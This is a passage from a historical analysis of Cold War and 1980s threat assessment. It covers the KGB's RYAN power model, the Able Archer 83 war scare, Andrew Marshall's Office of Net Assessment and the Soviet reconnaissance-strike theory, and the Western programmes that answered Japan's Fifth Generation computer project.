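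The KGB used a computer model to compare Soviet power with American power. The main public account of it is *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, that was secret until 2015. The model gave the combined military, economic and political power of the United States a fixed value of 100 and expressed Soviet power as a percentage of it. It eventually used some 40,000 weighted items of data. Its makers thought that the Soviet Union would be safe from an American first strike at 60 per cent, have a comfortable margin at 70 and be dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the score had dropped to 45 and was still falling. One source told American intelligence that the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within weeks if the score fell below 40, but nobody has produced a Soviet order to that effect.

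Because the model fixed American power at 100, the Soviet score could fall even while Soviet power grew. Suppose that Soviet power stood at 60, and that over several years American power grew by 20 per cent and Soviet power by 5 per cent. Soviet power would then be 63 against an American 120, and the Soviet score would fall from 60 to 52.5, closer to the danger line. This would happen even if American intentions had not changed and most of the American gain had come from computers and consumer goods. Since the Soviet economy was stagnating in those years, the model in effect turned economic failure at home into evidence of a threat from abroad.

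American behaviour gave Soviet leaders some reason to worry. In March 1983 Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and, two weeks later, announced research into a missile defence that might protect the United States from retaliation. American ships and aircraft had been probing Soviet borders. From late 1983 the United States was to station Pershing II missiles, which Soviet planners believed could reach Moscow in a few minutes, in West Germany. Americans described all of these as defensive, but someone in Moscow could read them as preparations for a first strike. The mistake in RYAN was to infer a plan to attack from those preparations, and to search for evidence in a way that could only increase suspicion.

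### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its headquarters staff practised moving from a conventional war in Europe to the use of nuclear weapons. NATO ran a similar exercise every year, but this one had new message formats and periods of radio silence, and some aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying dummy warheads. According to Gordievsky, KGB headquarters sent its stations an urgent telegram during the exercise that wrongly reported an alert at American bases and suggested that the countdown to an attack might have begun.

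The advisory board's 1990 report has the strongest evidence for a real war scare. The board described Soviet steps that American intelligence had seen only in earlier crises. Air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert, reconnaissance flights increased sharply, and helicopters moved nuclear warheads from storage to the units that would use them. In a letter that the State Department published in 2021, Leonard Perroots, an American general who handled intelligence for the Air Force in Europe at the time, wrote that one Soviet air army had received orders to prepare for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Perroots had seen some of this during the exercise and chose not to recommend a matching alert. The board praised his decision and concluded that the United States might have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger" without knowing it.

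Several historians doubt this account. Vojtech Mastny, a Cold War historian, argued in 2009 that Soviet and East European records show nothing like a crisis. Simon Miles went further in "The War Scare That Wasn't" (2020). Using archives in the former Eastern bloc, he found that Warsaw Pact intelligence had followed the exercise closely and understood that it was an exercise, and that in 1983 RYAN was still more a plan for a warning system than a working one. Rainer Rupp, a spy for East Germany inside NATO headquarters, also reported that the alliance was not preparing to attack. Danilevich told the BDM interviewers that the General Staff had been tense in those years but that nobody there expected an imminent strike.

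The board had American intercepts and photographs, which showed what Soviet units did but not why. Armies often raise their readiness while a rival exercises near the border, as a precaution against an attack that their commanders think unlikely. Miles had the papers of Moscow's allies, who might not have known everything, and the most important files of the KGB and the Soviet General Staff remain closed. The evidence fits a frightened intelligence service and some air units on an unusually serious alert better than it fits a Politburo about to start a war. A few armed aircraft on alert in Germany would still have been dangerous if Perroots had responded by raising the American alert.

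American analysts made a mistake of their own in May 1984, when they concluded in a special estimate that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war and that their talk of one was largely propaganda. The advisory board criticized the analysts for being too confident. The analysts knew that the United States had no plan to attack and found it hard to imagine that anyone sincerely thought it did. The Chinese and American respondents in the experiment by Kertzer and colleagues similarly took their own country's moves to be defensive.

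RYAN is therefore strong evidence of misperception on the Soviet side, and the estimate of 1984 is fair evidence of it on the American side. There is little sign of a spiral. No historian has traced a Soviet weapons programme or budget increase to RYAN, which mostly changed the work of intelligence officers, who kept filing its reports until 1991. Reagan responded by softening his tone. A week after Able Archer, he wrote in his diary that the Soviet leaders were so afraid of attack that someone ought to tell them nobody in Washington intended one. In January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech on relations with Moscow, and when Gordievsky's reports reached him through the British, he took them seriously. His aides had been working on a change of tone before the exercise, so Able Archer does not fully explain the shift.

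## Net assessment and the Soviet reading of American weapons

The CIA's estimators and their critics on Team B disagreed about the Soviet Union, but neither group was asked to study the United States. By custom, National Intelligence Estimates did not judge American forces, because the Pentagon did not want the CIA evaluating its work. So nobody in the process had to ask how Soviet forces would fare against American forces, or how American forces looked from Moscow. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which began work under Andrew Marshall in 1973, existed to study both questions.

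### How the office worked

President Nixon had wanted something broader, a series of assessments for the whole government. In March 1973 the National Security Council's *Program for National Net Assessment* (1973) announced this to the State Department, the Pentagon and the CIA, and called for a paper defining the assessments. Marshall, an economist by training who had spent more than twenty years at RAND, was handling the subject on the council's staff. That October he and the work moved to the Pentagon. He ran the office until January 2015, under eight presidents.

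*Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment* (Skypek, 2010) divides the method into four parts. Analysts follow trends over decades, because small yearly increases in a defence budget can look harmless even when they add up to a large one. They study doctrine, meaning how each side intends to fight. They look for asymmetries, areas where one side has an advantage. Then they test their ideas in scenarios, often war games, that run twenty or twenty-five years ahead. The office used the method to diagnose the military balance and left recommendations on weapons and policies to others.

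Marshall had explained in a 1966 RAND paper why counting forces was not enough. In 1940 German forces quickly beat French and British armies that were roughly as large and as well equipped, so someone comparing the numbers that spring would have forecast a stalemate. Early assessments did not always meet his standard. A 1974 Department of Defense memo agreed with the message of a draft on the naval balance but criticized its measures as so crude that a moderately well-informed opponent could discredit them. The memo also questioned the draft's account of what the two navies were for. The American navy had to cross oceans, while the Soviet navy had mainly to stop it and to guard its own missile submarines, so comparing them ship for ship did little to show whether either could do its job.

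Skypek thinks war games protect analysts against mirror imaging because one team has to play the rival. The protection depends on how well the players know the rival. An American colonel playing a Soviet marshal may rely on what he already believes, as the respondents in Kertzer's experiment did.

### The balance in Central Europe, worked through

During the Cold War, the office devoted much of its effort to the balance between NATO and the Warsaw Pact in Central Europe. Many of the papers are still secret, so the figures below are invented, but the steps follow Skypek's four parts.

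The trend in the 1970s favoured the Pact. The Soviet Union had enlarged and modernized its armies in Eastern Europe while the United States was fighting in Vietnam. It had also caught up in nuclear weapons, which made it harder to believe that the United States would answer an invasion with nuclear strikes.

Soviet doctrine required armies to spread out, so that one nuclear strike could not destroy them, and also to mass, so that they could break through. Soviet planners reconciled the two by arranging their forces in echelons. A first wave would open gaps in NATO's defences, and later waves, held far in the rear, would then drive through them. NATO planned to hold near the border until reinforcements arrived, many from across the Atlantic.

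The Pact's advantages were numbers and short distances. NATO was ahead in microelectronics, which might help it exploit a weakness in the Soviet plan, because the later waves would spend days on roads and railways before they could fight.

In the scenario, the Pact has 60 divisions in place and NATO has 30. Each side can add two a day for fifteen days once it starts mobilizing, and the Pact attacks fifteen days after it starts mobilizing. In the last column, NATO has weapons that can keep 20 of the Pact's divisions out of the battle.

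| NATO starts mobilizing | Pact divisions | NATO divisions | Pact advantage | Advantage if 20 Pact divisions never arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same day | 90 | 60 | 1.5 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 7 days later | 90 | 46 | 2.0 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 15 days later | 90 | 30 | 3.0 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |

A peacetime count gives the Warsaw Pact an advantage of 2 to 1. On the day of the attack, the ratio could be from 1.5 to 3, depending on how fast NATO governments decide. If the governments take a week, the new weapons bring the ratio back to 1.5, the same as if they had decided immediately.

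The last step is to calculate the ratio as a Soviet planner would. Suppose that Soviet planners will not attack with an advantage below 1.8 to 1, and that the weapons can in fact stop only five divisions. If NATO is a week late, the true ratio is 85 to 46, or 1.85, which just meets the Soviet threshold for an attack. If the planners believe that the weapons can stop 20 divisions, they calculate 1.5 and do not attack. NATO is then safer because the Soviets have overestimated its weapons. An analyst who tested only what the weapons could do would miss this, which is why Marshall's staff worked so hard to learn how the Soviet General Staff made its calculations.

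### The second offset and Marshal Ogarkov

The United States had made up for the Soviet Union's larger forces once before. In the 1950s President Eisenhower judged that matching the Soviet army division for division would damage the American economy, so he relied on nuclear weapons, including short-range ones in Europe. This policy, now usually called the first offset, became much less effective when the Soviet Union acquired similar weapons.

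From 1977 Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, and William Perry, his head of research, turned to electronics for a second offset. Perry wanted American forces to be able to see any important target on the battlefield, hit whatever they could see, and destroy whatever they could hit. They funded guided weapons, airborne radar, navigation satellites and stealth aircraft, which radar has trouble detecting. Assault Breaker, which the Pentagon's research agency began in 1978, combined several of these. An aircraft's radar would find tank columns far behind the front, and missiles would scatter small guided munitions over them. The Pentagon tested the parts but never fielded the whole system. NATO planners proposed their own version of deep attack on the later Soviet waves in 1981, and the US Army made such attacks part of its official doctrine, AirLand Battle, in 1982.

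In the chapter *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution* of his book *The Culture of Military Innovation* (2010), the Israeli strategy scholar Dima Adamsky describes two Soviet discussions that gradually merged. One began in the mid-1970s, before the Western doctrines existed, and grew out of the General Staff's habit of forecasting how science would change war. Its theorists counted two earlier revolutions in the twentieth century, the first brought by engines and aircraft and the second by nuclear weapons and missiles, and announced a third. The other discussion was about how to answer the American weapons. Soviet military journals published an unprecedented number of articles about these weapons from 1978, when military intelligence warned that NATO might soon achieve a technological surprise.

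Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff from 1977, argued most forcefully that accurate conventional weapons, linked to sensors and computers, were changing war so deeply that armies would need new ways to operate and organize. Soviet theorists thought such weapons could come close to the effect of tactical nuclear weapons. Most American officers at the time saw them as a way to stop the second wave of a Soviet attack in Germany.

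Soviet officers already had a theory that fit the American weapons. In the 1930s Mikhail Tukhachevsky and others had developed "deep operations", in which an army strikes the whole depth of the enemy's position at once, and Ogarkov wrote an encyclopedia article on the idea in 1976. Soviet analysts tended to assume that the Americans were building what a Soviet staff officer would have built with American technology. This mirror imaging made the American programme look more coherent than it was. According to American sources that Adamsky cites, the Soviet analysts who studied the Assault Breaker tests gave the US military far more credit than it deserved.

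The Soviet term for the full combination of sensors, command networks and long-range weapons was the "reconnaissance-strike complex". Soviet authors attributed the concept to the United States, and their military dictionary listed it as a foreign term. American specialists thought it was an exclusively Soviet idea with no equivalent American term. The Soviets had worked out in theory how to combine the parts, most of which the Americans had built.

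### Adding to Soviet worries

Marshall's staff noticed the Soviet writings in the mid to late 1970s. In his foreword to Krepinevich's *The Military-Technical Revolution* (2002), Marshall recalled that the Soviet military had seemed very concerned, and that his office had decided "it would be useful to intensify those concerns" by investing further in the weapons that worried them.

He had already recommended this kind of policy in a 1972 RAND paper, which urged American planners to treat the rivalry as a long competition and steer it towards areas where the Soviet Union would spend a great deal for little gain. Bombers became the standard example. Soviet leaders remembered the German air attacks of June 1941, and American bombers gave them a reason to keep buying anti-aircraft missiles, which could not threaten the United States. By the early 1980s the Pentagon estimated that the Soviet Union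 had about 10,000 anti-aircraft missile launchers and 2,500 interceptor aircraft, while the United States had dismantled most of its own air defences. The policy resembles reflexive control, except that it used real weapons and required no false information.

Marshall's account is good evidence of what he intended, even though he wrote it more than twenty years later, but it is weak evidence that the policy made a difference. He did not control the budget, and Brown and Perry had enough reason to buy precision weapons just to defend Germany.

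Soviet plans changed more than Soviet spending did. The General Staff revived the fast armoured groups of the Second World War, which were to break into NATO's rear before deep strikes could take effect, and rehearsed them in a large exercise in 1981. General Danilevich, a war planner who later spoke to the BDM interviewers, drafted a secret five-volume guide to operations that incorporated the new ideas. In 1983 the General Staff developed its first concept of a future war fought with conventional weapons alone.

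But Ogarkov could not get the money to equip the army for such a war. He had opposed the invasion of Afghanistan and quarrelled with the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, over procurement, and he lost his post in September 1984. The General Staff argued for a larger budget and more control over industry, but the political leadership refused. Leslie Gelb, an American journalist, later wrote that Ogarkov told him in 1983 that the Soviet Union could not catch up in modern arms without an economic revolution, and wondered whether it could have one without a political revolution. If the American programme was meant to draw Moscow into ruinous spending on precision weapons, it failed. It may have helped to convince some Soviet officers that their system could not compete. That would have mattered more, but nobody has found a way to measure it.

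The policy also had a danger that Marshall did not mention in the foreword. Soviet and Russian theorists concluded that a defender who waited for the first blow would probably lose, so defence might have to begin with a pre-emptive strike. They also thought it was becoming almost impossible to tell a defensive counteroffensive from an attack. Jervis had identified these as the conditions that make a security dilemma worst. If Marshall's policy added to Soviet fear, it did so in the years of RYAN and Able Archer, when a more frightened General Staff was also a risk to the United States.

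### The 1992 assessment and the Gulf War

In August 1991 Marshall asked Andrew Krepinevich, an Army officer on his staff, to find out whether the Soviet theorists had been right. Krepinevich finished a first version of his assessment in July 1992. He defined a military-technical revolution as new technology, built into military systems, combining with new ways of operating and new forms of organization to fundamentally change how forces fight. Technology alone was not enough, since the French also had tanks in 1940 but the Germans had worked out how to use theirs. Krepinevich compared the American position to the early 1920s, with perhaps one or two decades of change still to come.

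He and Marshall agreed with the Soviet theorists that a period of major change had begun, and they adopted the Soviet vocabulary. Both "military-technical revolution" and "revolution in military affairs" were Soviet phrases. The office later preferred the second because some readers took the first to be only about equipment.

The Gulf War is the obvious competing explanation for American interest in the idea. In early 1991 an American-led coalition defeated one of the world's largest armies in six weeks, and television showed guided bombs hitting buildings. A general could conclude that war had changed without having heard of Ogarkov. In his cover memo to the defence secretary, in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *The Military-Technical Revolution* (1992), Marshall himself reported a surprising degree of consensus that a revolution was under way and added that "Desert Storm had a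 major role in creating this consensus". Chinese commanders, who had not taken part in the exchange between Soviet theorists and Marshall's office, also changed course after the war, adopting new guidelines in 1993 for fighting local wars under high-technology conditions.

Marshall's office nevertheless had the idea before the war. In the mid-1980s he and the economist Charles Wolf led a working group for a government commission, and major change in warfare was one of three developments they wanted planners to watch. In December 1990, before the bombing of Iraq began, he told Krepinevich that he wanted to study how military competition might change.

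In May 1994, three years after the war, Marshall complained in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *RMA Update* (1994) that current ideas about how warfare might change were still "almost entirely derived from Russian writings". The American services had won that war with the new weapons, yet he could find nobody in them whose vision matched that of the air and tank enthusiasts of the 1920s.

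Soviet theory seems to have given Marshall's office its vocabulary and much of its argument, while the Gulf War persuaded the rest of the Pentagon to listen to an assessment that might otherwise have stayed locked away. If Americans had not read the Soviet writings, they would probably have drawn a narrower lesson from the war, about the quality of their bombs. Soviet and American officers would have agreed on some points anyway, because both were watching the same advances in microelectronics.

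The Americans borrowed a theory that the Soviets had built by studying American weapons, an unusual case of emulation. Soviet analysts had exaggerated what those weapons could do when they first wrote about them. By 1992 Krepinevich thought the reconnaissance-strike complex might have first appeared in Iraq.

The idea had little effect on spending at first. John Deutch, a senior Pentagon official, led a steering group with five task forces, and Marshall's staff held three-day meetings with each of the armed services in turn. Perry, who had returned to the Pentagon, asked how the revolution should affect the budget. Marshall mainly advised putting more effort into finding new concepts, and he expected little attention from the services until their budgets stopped falling. The idea had more influence later, in the joint staff's plans of the mid-1990s and in the "transformation" programme of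 Donald Rumsfeld, defence secretary from 2001.

### The critics

Several critics doubted that there had been a revolution. In "Victory Misunderstood" (1996), the American military scholar Stephen Biddle argued that American technology was so deadly in the Gulf War because Iraqi troops made serious mistakes, and that a more skilful enemy would have suffered much less. Only about 8 per cent of the munitions that American aircraft used in that war were guided. In 2003 a small, fast American force took Baghdad in three weeks, but the United States could not then control the country.

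Krepinevich had made some of these points himself. He warned in 1992 that the United States had used only a fraction of the new systems' potential in the Gulf War and had needed nearly six months to integrate them, and that Iraq could have taken simple steps to blunt them. He can fairly claim that Rumsfeld's planners took the technology and neglected the rest of his argument. But a forecast that allows decades for a revolution to arrive is hard to disprove, and Biddle's objection still applies to anyone who treats the Gulf War as proof of one.

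Others thought that the office exaggerated threats. Michael Desch, an American political scientist, argued in *The National Interest* in 2014 that Marshall's admirers had inflated his achievements. The 1994 memo gives some support to the criticism that the office exaggerated threats. In it, Marshall observed that innovation between the world wars had gone better where planners had a specific opponent in mind, as the American and Japanese navies did with each other. This view gave his office a reason to find an opponent, and after the Soviet Union collapsed his staff turned increasingly to China.

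Defenders reply that the office was right about China. An article from CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, credits the office with foreseeing China's challenge to the American-led order decades in advance. The forecast came true, but Chinese officers were reading Marshall at the time. The introduction to RUSI's *Andrew Marshall*, a podcast episode from a London defence institute, describes him as "the great hero" of Chinese officers who followed American military technology and claimed to have translated every word he wrote. Some of the Chinese build-up may therefore have been a response to the Pentagon's interest in China, which would be reflexive threat assessment. The public evidence does not show how large a part this played.

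Secrecy makes the office's record hard to judge. Its reputation rests heavily on the 1992 assessment, which Marshall called untypical because it used very little classified information and drew on many panels instead of one person or a small group. Few people outside the government have been able to compare the ordinary assessments with what happened later.

### Closure in 2025 and after

The critics who finally prevailed cared more about money than Soviet theory. Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, had questioned the office's contracts for years. According to *Hegseth Guts Pentagon Office That Gifted Lucrative Contracts* (2025), a hostile article in the conservative magazine The Federalist, he wrote several letters in 2020 about the office's payments to Stefan Halper, an academic who had also been an FBI source. In February 2025 he asked Pete Hegseth, the new defence secretary,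 whether the Pentagon still needed the office, and requested information on its net assessments since 2007.

On 13 March Hegseth signed a memo "disestablishing" the Office of Net Assessment. Breaking Defense (2025) reported in *Hegseth 'disestablishing' Office of Net Assessment* that he ordered the Pentagon to reassign the civilian staff, return the officers to their services and end the office's contracts. He also asked his deputy for a plan within 30 days to rebuild the office in line with Hegseth's priorities. Grassley welcomed the closure of what he called a "wasteful and ineffective office" in a statement quoted by The Independent, and put the saving at more than $20 million a year.

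The Office of Net Assessment had about a dozen staff and cost between $10 million and $20 million a year, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025), which carried a New York Times report. That was at most one dollar in every 40,000 of the Pentagon's budget of about $850 billion. Grassley's question about what the office had produced is more useful than the question of its cost, but the answer is not in any public record. James Baker succeeded Marshall in 2015, when the defence secretary wanted more work on near-term threats, which other parts of the Pentagon also study.

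In *Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust*, Krepinevich called for the decision to be reversed urgently. *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), from RSIS in Singapore, warned that the Pentagon would understand Chinese strategy less well and that the risk of miscalculation would grow. The first fear is reasonable, since few other offices had the job of comparing both sides over decades. The second depends on the assumption that the office always tried to calm a rivalry, but in the 1970s Marshall wanted to make Soviet officers more worried.

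The Washington Post reported in October 2025 that Hegseth had restored the office with a lower status and a smaller budget. The following May, Defense One (2026) described the closure as temporary. Yet a Department of Defense (2026) list of senior posts from June 2026 still recorded the office and its directorship as disestablished, and named no director after Baker. The accounts may both be right if the revived office no longer has a director who advises the defence secretary directly, but the Pentagon has not publicly explained the difference. Baker joined the AI company Anthropic in May 2026 to lead analysis of how AI is affecting American institutions and competition with China.

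## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and the Western response

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) announced a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers, which would reason with stored knowledge and communicate with people in ordinary language. While Marshall's staff were studying Soviet writings on precision weapons, another part of the Pentagon was studying this plan. Within three years the United States, Britain and the European Community had started large computing programmes of their own. Japan was an ally and nobody feared an attack from it, so the contest was over markets and prestige. This was the first time that governments responded to a foreign plan for artificial intelligence, and they left an unusually frank record of how they did so.

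### What Japan announced

Engineers counted computer generations by the parts inside the machines. The first generation used vacuum tubes, the second transistors, the third integrated circuits and the fourth chips with many thousands of components. MITI wanted the fifth to differ in function as well as parts. Its computers would handle "knowledge information processing", a vague term that suggested something like intelligence.

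In 1982 the ministry and the main Japanese computer companies set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo. Its director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, borrowed about 40 young engineers from the companies for three years at a time. He made two technical choices that set the project apart from most computing research abroad.

The first was logic programming. The programmer writes facts and rules, and the machine works out what follows from them, whereas in an ordinary programming language the programmer writes instructions for the machine to carry out in order. For example, given the facts that Aiko is Ben's parent and Ben is Chika's parent, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the machine can work out that Aiko is Chika's grandparent without instructions for finding the answer. Each such step is a logical inference.

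The second choice was parallel hardware, in which many processors work on one problem at once. Fuchi thought the two belonged together because a machine answering a question in logic often has many rules to try, and different processors can try them at the same time. ICOT aimed for 100 million inferences per second, when a typical workstation managed about 100,000. Reaching that speed in ten years meant doubling it every year. The schedule allowed three years for early research, four for building the parts and three for a complete prototype.

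Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, put the project's staff at around 100 engineers and its cost from 1982 to 1992 at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million. At the 1982 exchange rate of about 250 yen to the dollar, the same sum would have been a little over $200 million.

The project was partly a response to foreigners who often accused Japan of living off imported science, a charge many Japanese accepted. Ehud Shapiro, an Israeli computer scientist who visited ICOT in 1982, reported that it was meant to refute the charge by doing original research and sharing the results. The project's main ideas were nonetheless European and American. Alain Colmerauer in Marseille and Robert Kowalski in London had invented logic programming, and it also drew on parallel-machine research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

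### How foreigners described it

MITI presented the plan at an international conference in Tokyo, with foreign scientists among the speakers and government delegations in the audience. Foreign officials therefore heard it firsthand, as few readers of a foreign strategy do, but they still came away with different ideas of it. Warren, a British specialist in logic programming, recalled in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* that the original plan was broad and fuzzy, with some apparently grandiose aims. Fuchi's own idea was much narrower, and Warren thought people took some time to understand it. Bibel (1992) explained in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* that the first report had included a vision of intelligent machines for political reasons, and that the public had mistaken this vision for the project's targets. Robert Cooper, who ran the Pentagon's research agency, thought Japan mostly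 wanted machine translation, because its language put it at a disadvantage in dealing with the West.

The most alarming description of the project came from two Americans, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck. Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, had pioneered expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. McCorduck had written a history of artificial intelligence. *The Fifth Generation: Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Computer Challenge to the World* (1983) predicted that the Japanese project would largely succeed, that systems built on expert knowledge would dominate computing by the 1990s, and that the United States would fall behind unless it organized a comparable effort. Feigenbaum knew the Japanese researchers well. He may well have been sincere, but he was not neutral. The Pentagon's research agency had funded him for years, and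 in testimony to a House committee he named it as one of the bodies that could respond.

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", reviewed the book for the American libertarian magazine Reason (1983). He expected the Japanese project to succeed in building parallel machines to run logic programs, which he considered straightforward engineering. Giving computers common sense, he wrote, required scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he visited ICOT and asked who was working on common sense, he was told "no-one". He also pointed out that the project's 40 people were a tiny part of Japan's computer effort.

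McCarthy thought the alarm had as much to do with the West as with Japan. Productivity had stagnated, Japan had taken the lead in car production, and journalists had tired of the energy crisis and were looking for something else to worry about. He did not object to more American research, but he warned against a single national plan modelled on the Apollo moon programme. Apollo's planners knew most of the steps when they began, and they cut whatever did not serve the plan. He thought such cuts would be disastrous in a field where nobody could tell which research would matter.

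### Strategic Computing and the use of Japan

A rival's plan can cause a programme, or officials can cite it to win funding for a programme they already wanted. It is a cause if, without it, officials would not have started the programme or would have designed it differently. The two can overlap, because when officials persuade a legislature by citing the plan, it helps cause the budget even if it did not inspire the programme. The same question arises over China's 2017 plan and over the companies that cite China today.

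The American programme is the best place to test this because of Roland and Shiman's history, *Strategic Computing* (2002). The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the Pentagon, commissioned the book and then withdrew its funding. The two historians never got full access to DARPA's files, but former employees gave them papers kept in attics and garages.

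Robert Kahn, who helped design the basic protocols of the internet, took over DARPA's computing office in 1979. The agency had cut basic computer research in the mid-1970s, and he accepted the job only on condition that the office's budget would grow. By 1982 it had reached $82 million a year. Roland and Shiman give three reasons why he then wanted much more. He believed that whichever country led in computing would lead the world. He also thought that chips, parallel machines and artificial intelligence were all ready for rapid progress. The third reason was Japan's announcement of the Fifth Generation project, which came two years after he began pressing for a larger budget.

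Kahn suggested a large new programme to Cooper, his director, in the autumn of 1981, just as MITI was presenting its plan. The written versions followed over the next two years.

| Draft | Main justification | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| September 1982 | Japan | $648–730 million over six years |
| May 1983 | The Soviet Union | $689 million for the first phase |
| October 1983 | Military need | About $600 million over five years |

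In the first draft of DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), Kahn wrote that the Japanese planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general-purpose AI technology, and he called the field the last bastion of American leadership in computing. Eight months later, the Soviet Union had replaced Japan as the rival used to justify the plan. The executive summary of the published version argued from battlefield needs and did not mention Japan. Research on chips, parallel machines and AI remained central throughout, and the proposed cost changed by less than a fifth, which suggests that fear of Japan had not determined the design.

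The Japanese project also had little influence on the programme's contents. Cooper insisted on military goals that Congress could understand, so the final plan included a robot vehicle for the Army, a computer assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the Navy manage a battle. One of the few things the two projects had in common was dataflow, a design for parallel machines that ICOT had adopted but that originated in the United States.

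Cooper and Kahn visited Japan to judge the threat. They concluded that the Japanese were far behind the United States in computing and AI and were pursuing the wrong approach. Cooper still presented Japan as a threat in Washington. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later told historians, adding that he had gone to Japan specifically to collect material for the argument.

Cooper said this years later, after the Japanese project had disappointed its admirers and it was easy to claim never to have feared it. At the time, Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's main computer science laboratory, feared that Japanese companies would bring American ideas to market first, and he wrote to the presidents of computer companies to warn them. Richard DeLauer, Cooper's superior at the Pentagon, was also alarmed. The drafts of 1982 and 1983 are better evidence than Cooper's recollection,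 and they support it.

Congress took the threat more seriously than DARPA did. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper that the agency seemed indifferent to Japan. He said Japan was about to do to American computer firms what it had done to car makers. He advised Cooper to spend much more than the $50 million he was requesting for the first year. Congress approved the programme that autumn, and President Reagan signed the law on 8 December 1983.

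Roland and Shiman conclude that the argument about Japan did the most to win support for the programme in Congress, though Kahn and Cooper believed it less than any other. Roland and Shiman decline to guess whether the programme would have existed without it. Reagan was raising defence spending steeply anyway, so Kahn would probably have received some of the money. The Japanese plan most likely made the programme bigger or quicker to start, but had little effect on its content.

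Kahn and Cooper knew that Congress had an exaggerated idea of Japan, and they had a strong incentive not to correct it. Similarly, during the missile gap, the Air Force wanted more missiles and produced the highest estimates of Soviet missile numbers, though it seems to have believed its estimates.

### MCC, Alvey and ESPRIT

American companies organised their own response. Early in 1982 William Norris, chairman of the computer maker Control Data, called eighteen industry leaders to a meeting in Florida, partly because of Dertouzos's warnings. The meeting led to the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a joint laboratory in Austin, Texas, run by Admiral Bobby Inman, a former head of the National Security Agency. It opened in September 1983 with nineteen member companies, which invested about $300 million over the next eight years. Members paid for the research programmes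 that interested them and had exclusive use of the resulting patents for three years.

MCC's founders wanted the benefits they believed Japanese firms drew from working together under MITI, without an American ministry in charge. Competitors in the United States had rarely pooled research in this way, partly for fear of antitrust law. IBM and AT&T, which had both recently been in trouble with the Justice Department, stayed out. In 1984 Congress reduced the damages companies risked by cooperating, and by 1991 more than 173 research consortia had registered with the government.

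Japan played a larger part in the creation of MCC than in that of Strategic Computing, but the 1981 plan was only part of the reason. Japanese companies had already overtaken American ones in memory chips, and the Pentagon had started a $320 million programme to improve its own chips in 1979. American executives could see Japan's success in chips in their own sales figures. That success also made the AI plan believable, because many people assumed that a ministry that had helped to win one market could help to win another.

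Japan invited Britain to take part in the project, and in October 1981 the Department of Industry sent civil servants, academics and business people to the Tokyo conference. ICL, the main British computer maker, was negotiating with the Japanese firm Fujitsu to ensure its own survival, and judging by those talks, cooperation seemed possible only in narrow areas. The government then asked a committee under John Alvey, an executive at British Telecom, what Britain should do by itself. In 1983 it approved the committee's proposal for joint research by companies and universities. The resulting Alvey Programme was to cost £350 million over five years, of which the government would pay £200 million and industry the rest.

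British AI researchers had wanted such funding since 1973, when a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill led to cuts. Like Kahn, they had a request ready before the Japanese plan appeared. But the British government showed little interest in the request until its delegation returned from Tokyo, so the Japanese plan influenced at least the timing of the government's response.

The European Community's programme was ESPRIT (European Strategic Programme for Research and Development in Information Technology). A pilot phase began in 1983. In 1984 governments approved a first five-year phase worth 1.5 billion ECU (the accounting unit that preceded the euro), funded equally by the Community and industry. Étienne Davignon, the European commissioner for industry, was already pressing the large electronics firms to work together, and he was at least as worried about IBM as about Japan.

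Philip Treleaven, a computer scientist at University College London who advised the European Commission, nevertheless gave the Tokyo conference most of the credit for the Western response. In his *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, he recalled that the government delegations concluded that Japan had a fundamentally better way to organize industrial research and that the project might make it the world leader in computer products. He named ESPRIT and Alvey as the response. Bibel went further and called MCC, Alvey and ESPRIT direct consequences of the Japanese project.

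Warren wrote that Alvey and MCC were responses to a perceived threat, while two other new institutes, the Swedish Institute of Computer Science and the European Computer-Industry Research Centre in Munich, were inspired by the scientific idea behind the Japanese project and did research very similar to ICOT's. These two are the clearest cases of emulation in the technical sense, and they seem to have come more from admiration than from fear.

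The table sets the Japanese project beside the four main responses.

| Programme | Approved or opened | Money | Japan's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982 | ¥54 billion over ten years | — |
| Strategic Computing (US government) | 1983 | $1 billion over ten years | Mainly a sales argument |
| MCC (US companies) | 1983 | $300 million over eight years | A cause, along with Japan's success in chips |
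| Alvey (Britain) | 1983 | £350 million over five years | A cause of the timing and the form |
| ESPRIT (European Community) | 1984 | 1.5 billion ECU over five years | One cause among several |

At the exchange rates of the time, the four Western responses add up to very roughly $3 billion, about seven times what Japan spent on the Fifth Generation project. This comparison slightly overstates the gap, because the Western programmes covered chips and software of all kinds, while Japan funded much of its work in those areas outside the project. Even so, anyone who judged the Japanese effort by the size of the Western response would have greatly overestimated it.

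### What the programmes achieved

ICOT reached its main technical target. Bibel reported in June 1992 that the institute's parallel machines ran at 100 million inferences per second, and that its researchers had written an operating system of about 133,000 lines in their own logic language, which many specialists had thought impractical. He judged that the economic impact so far was probably close to zero, but he expected it to grow.

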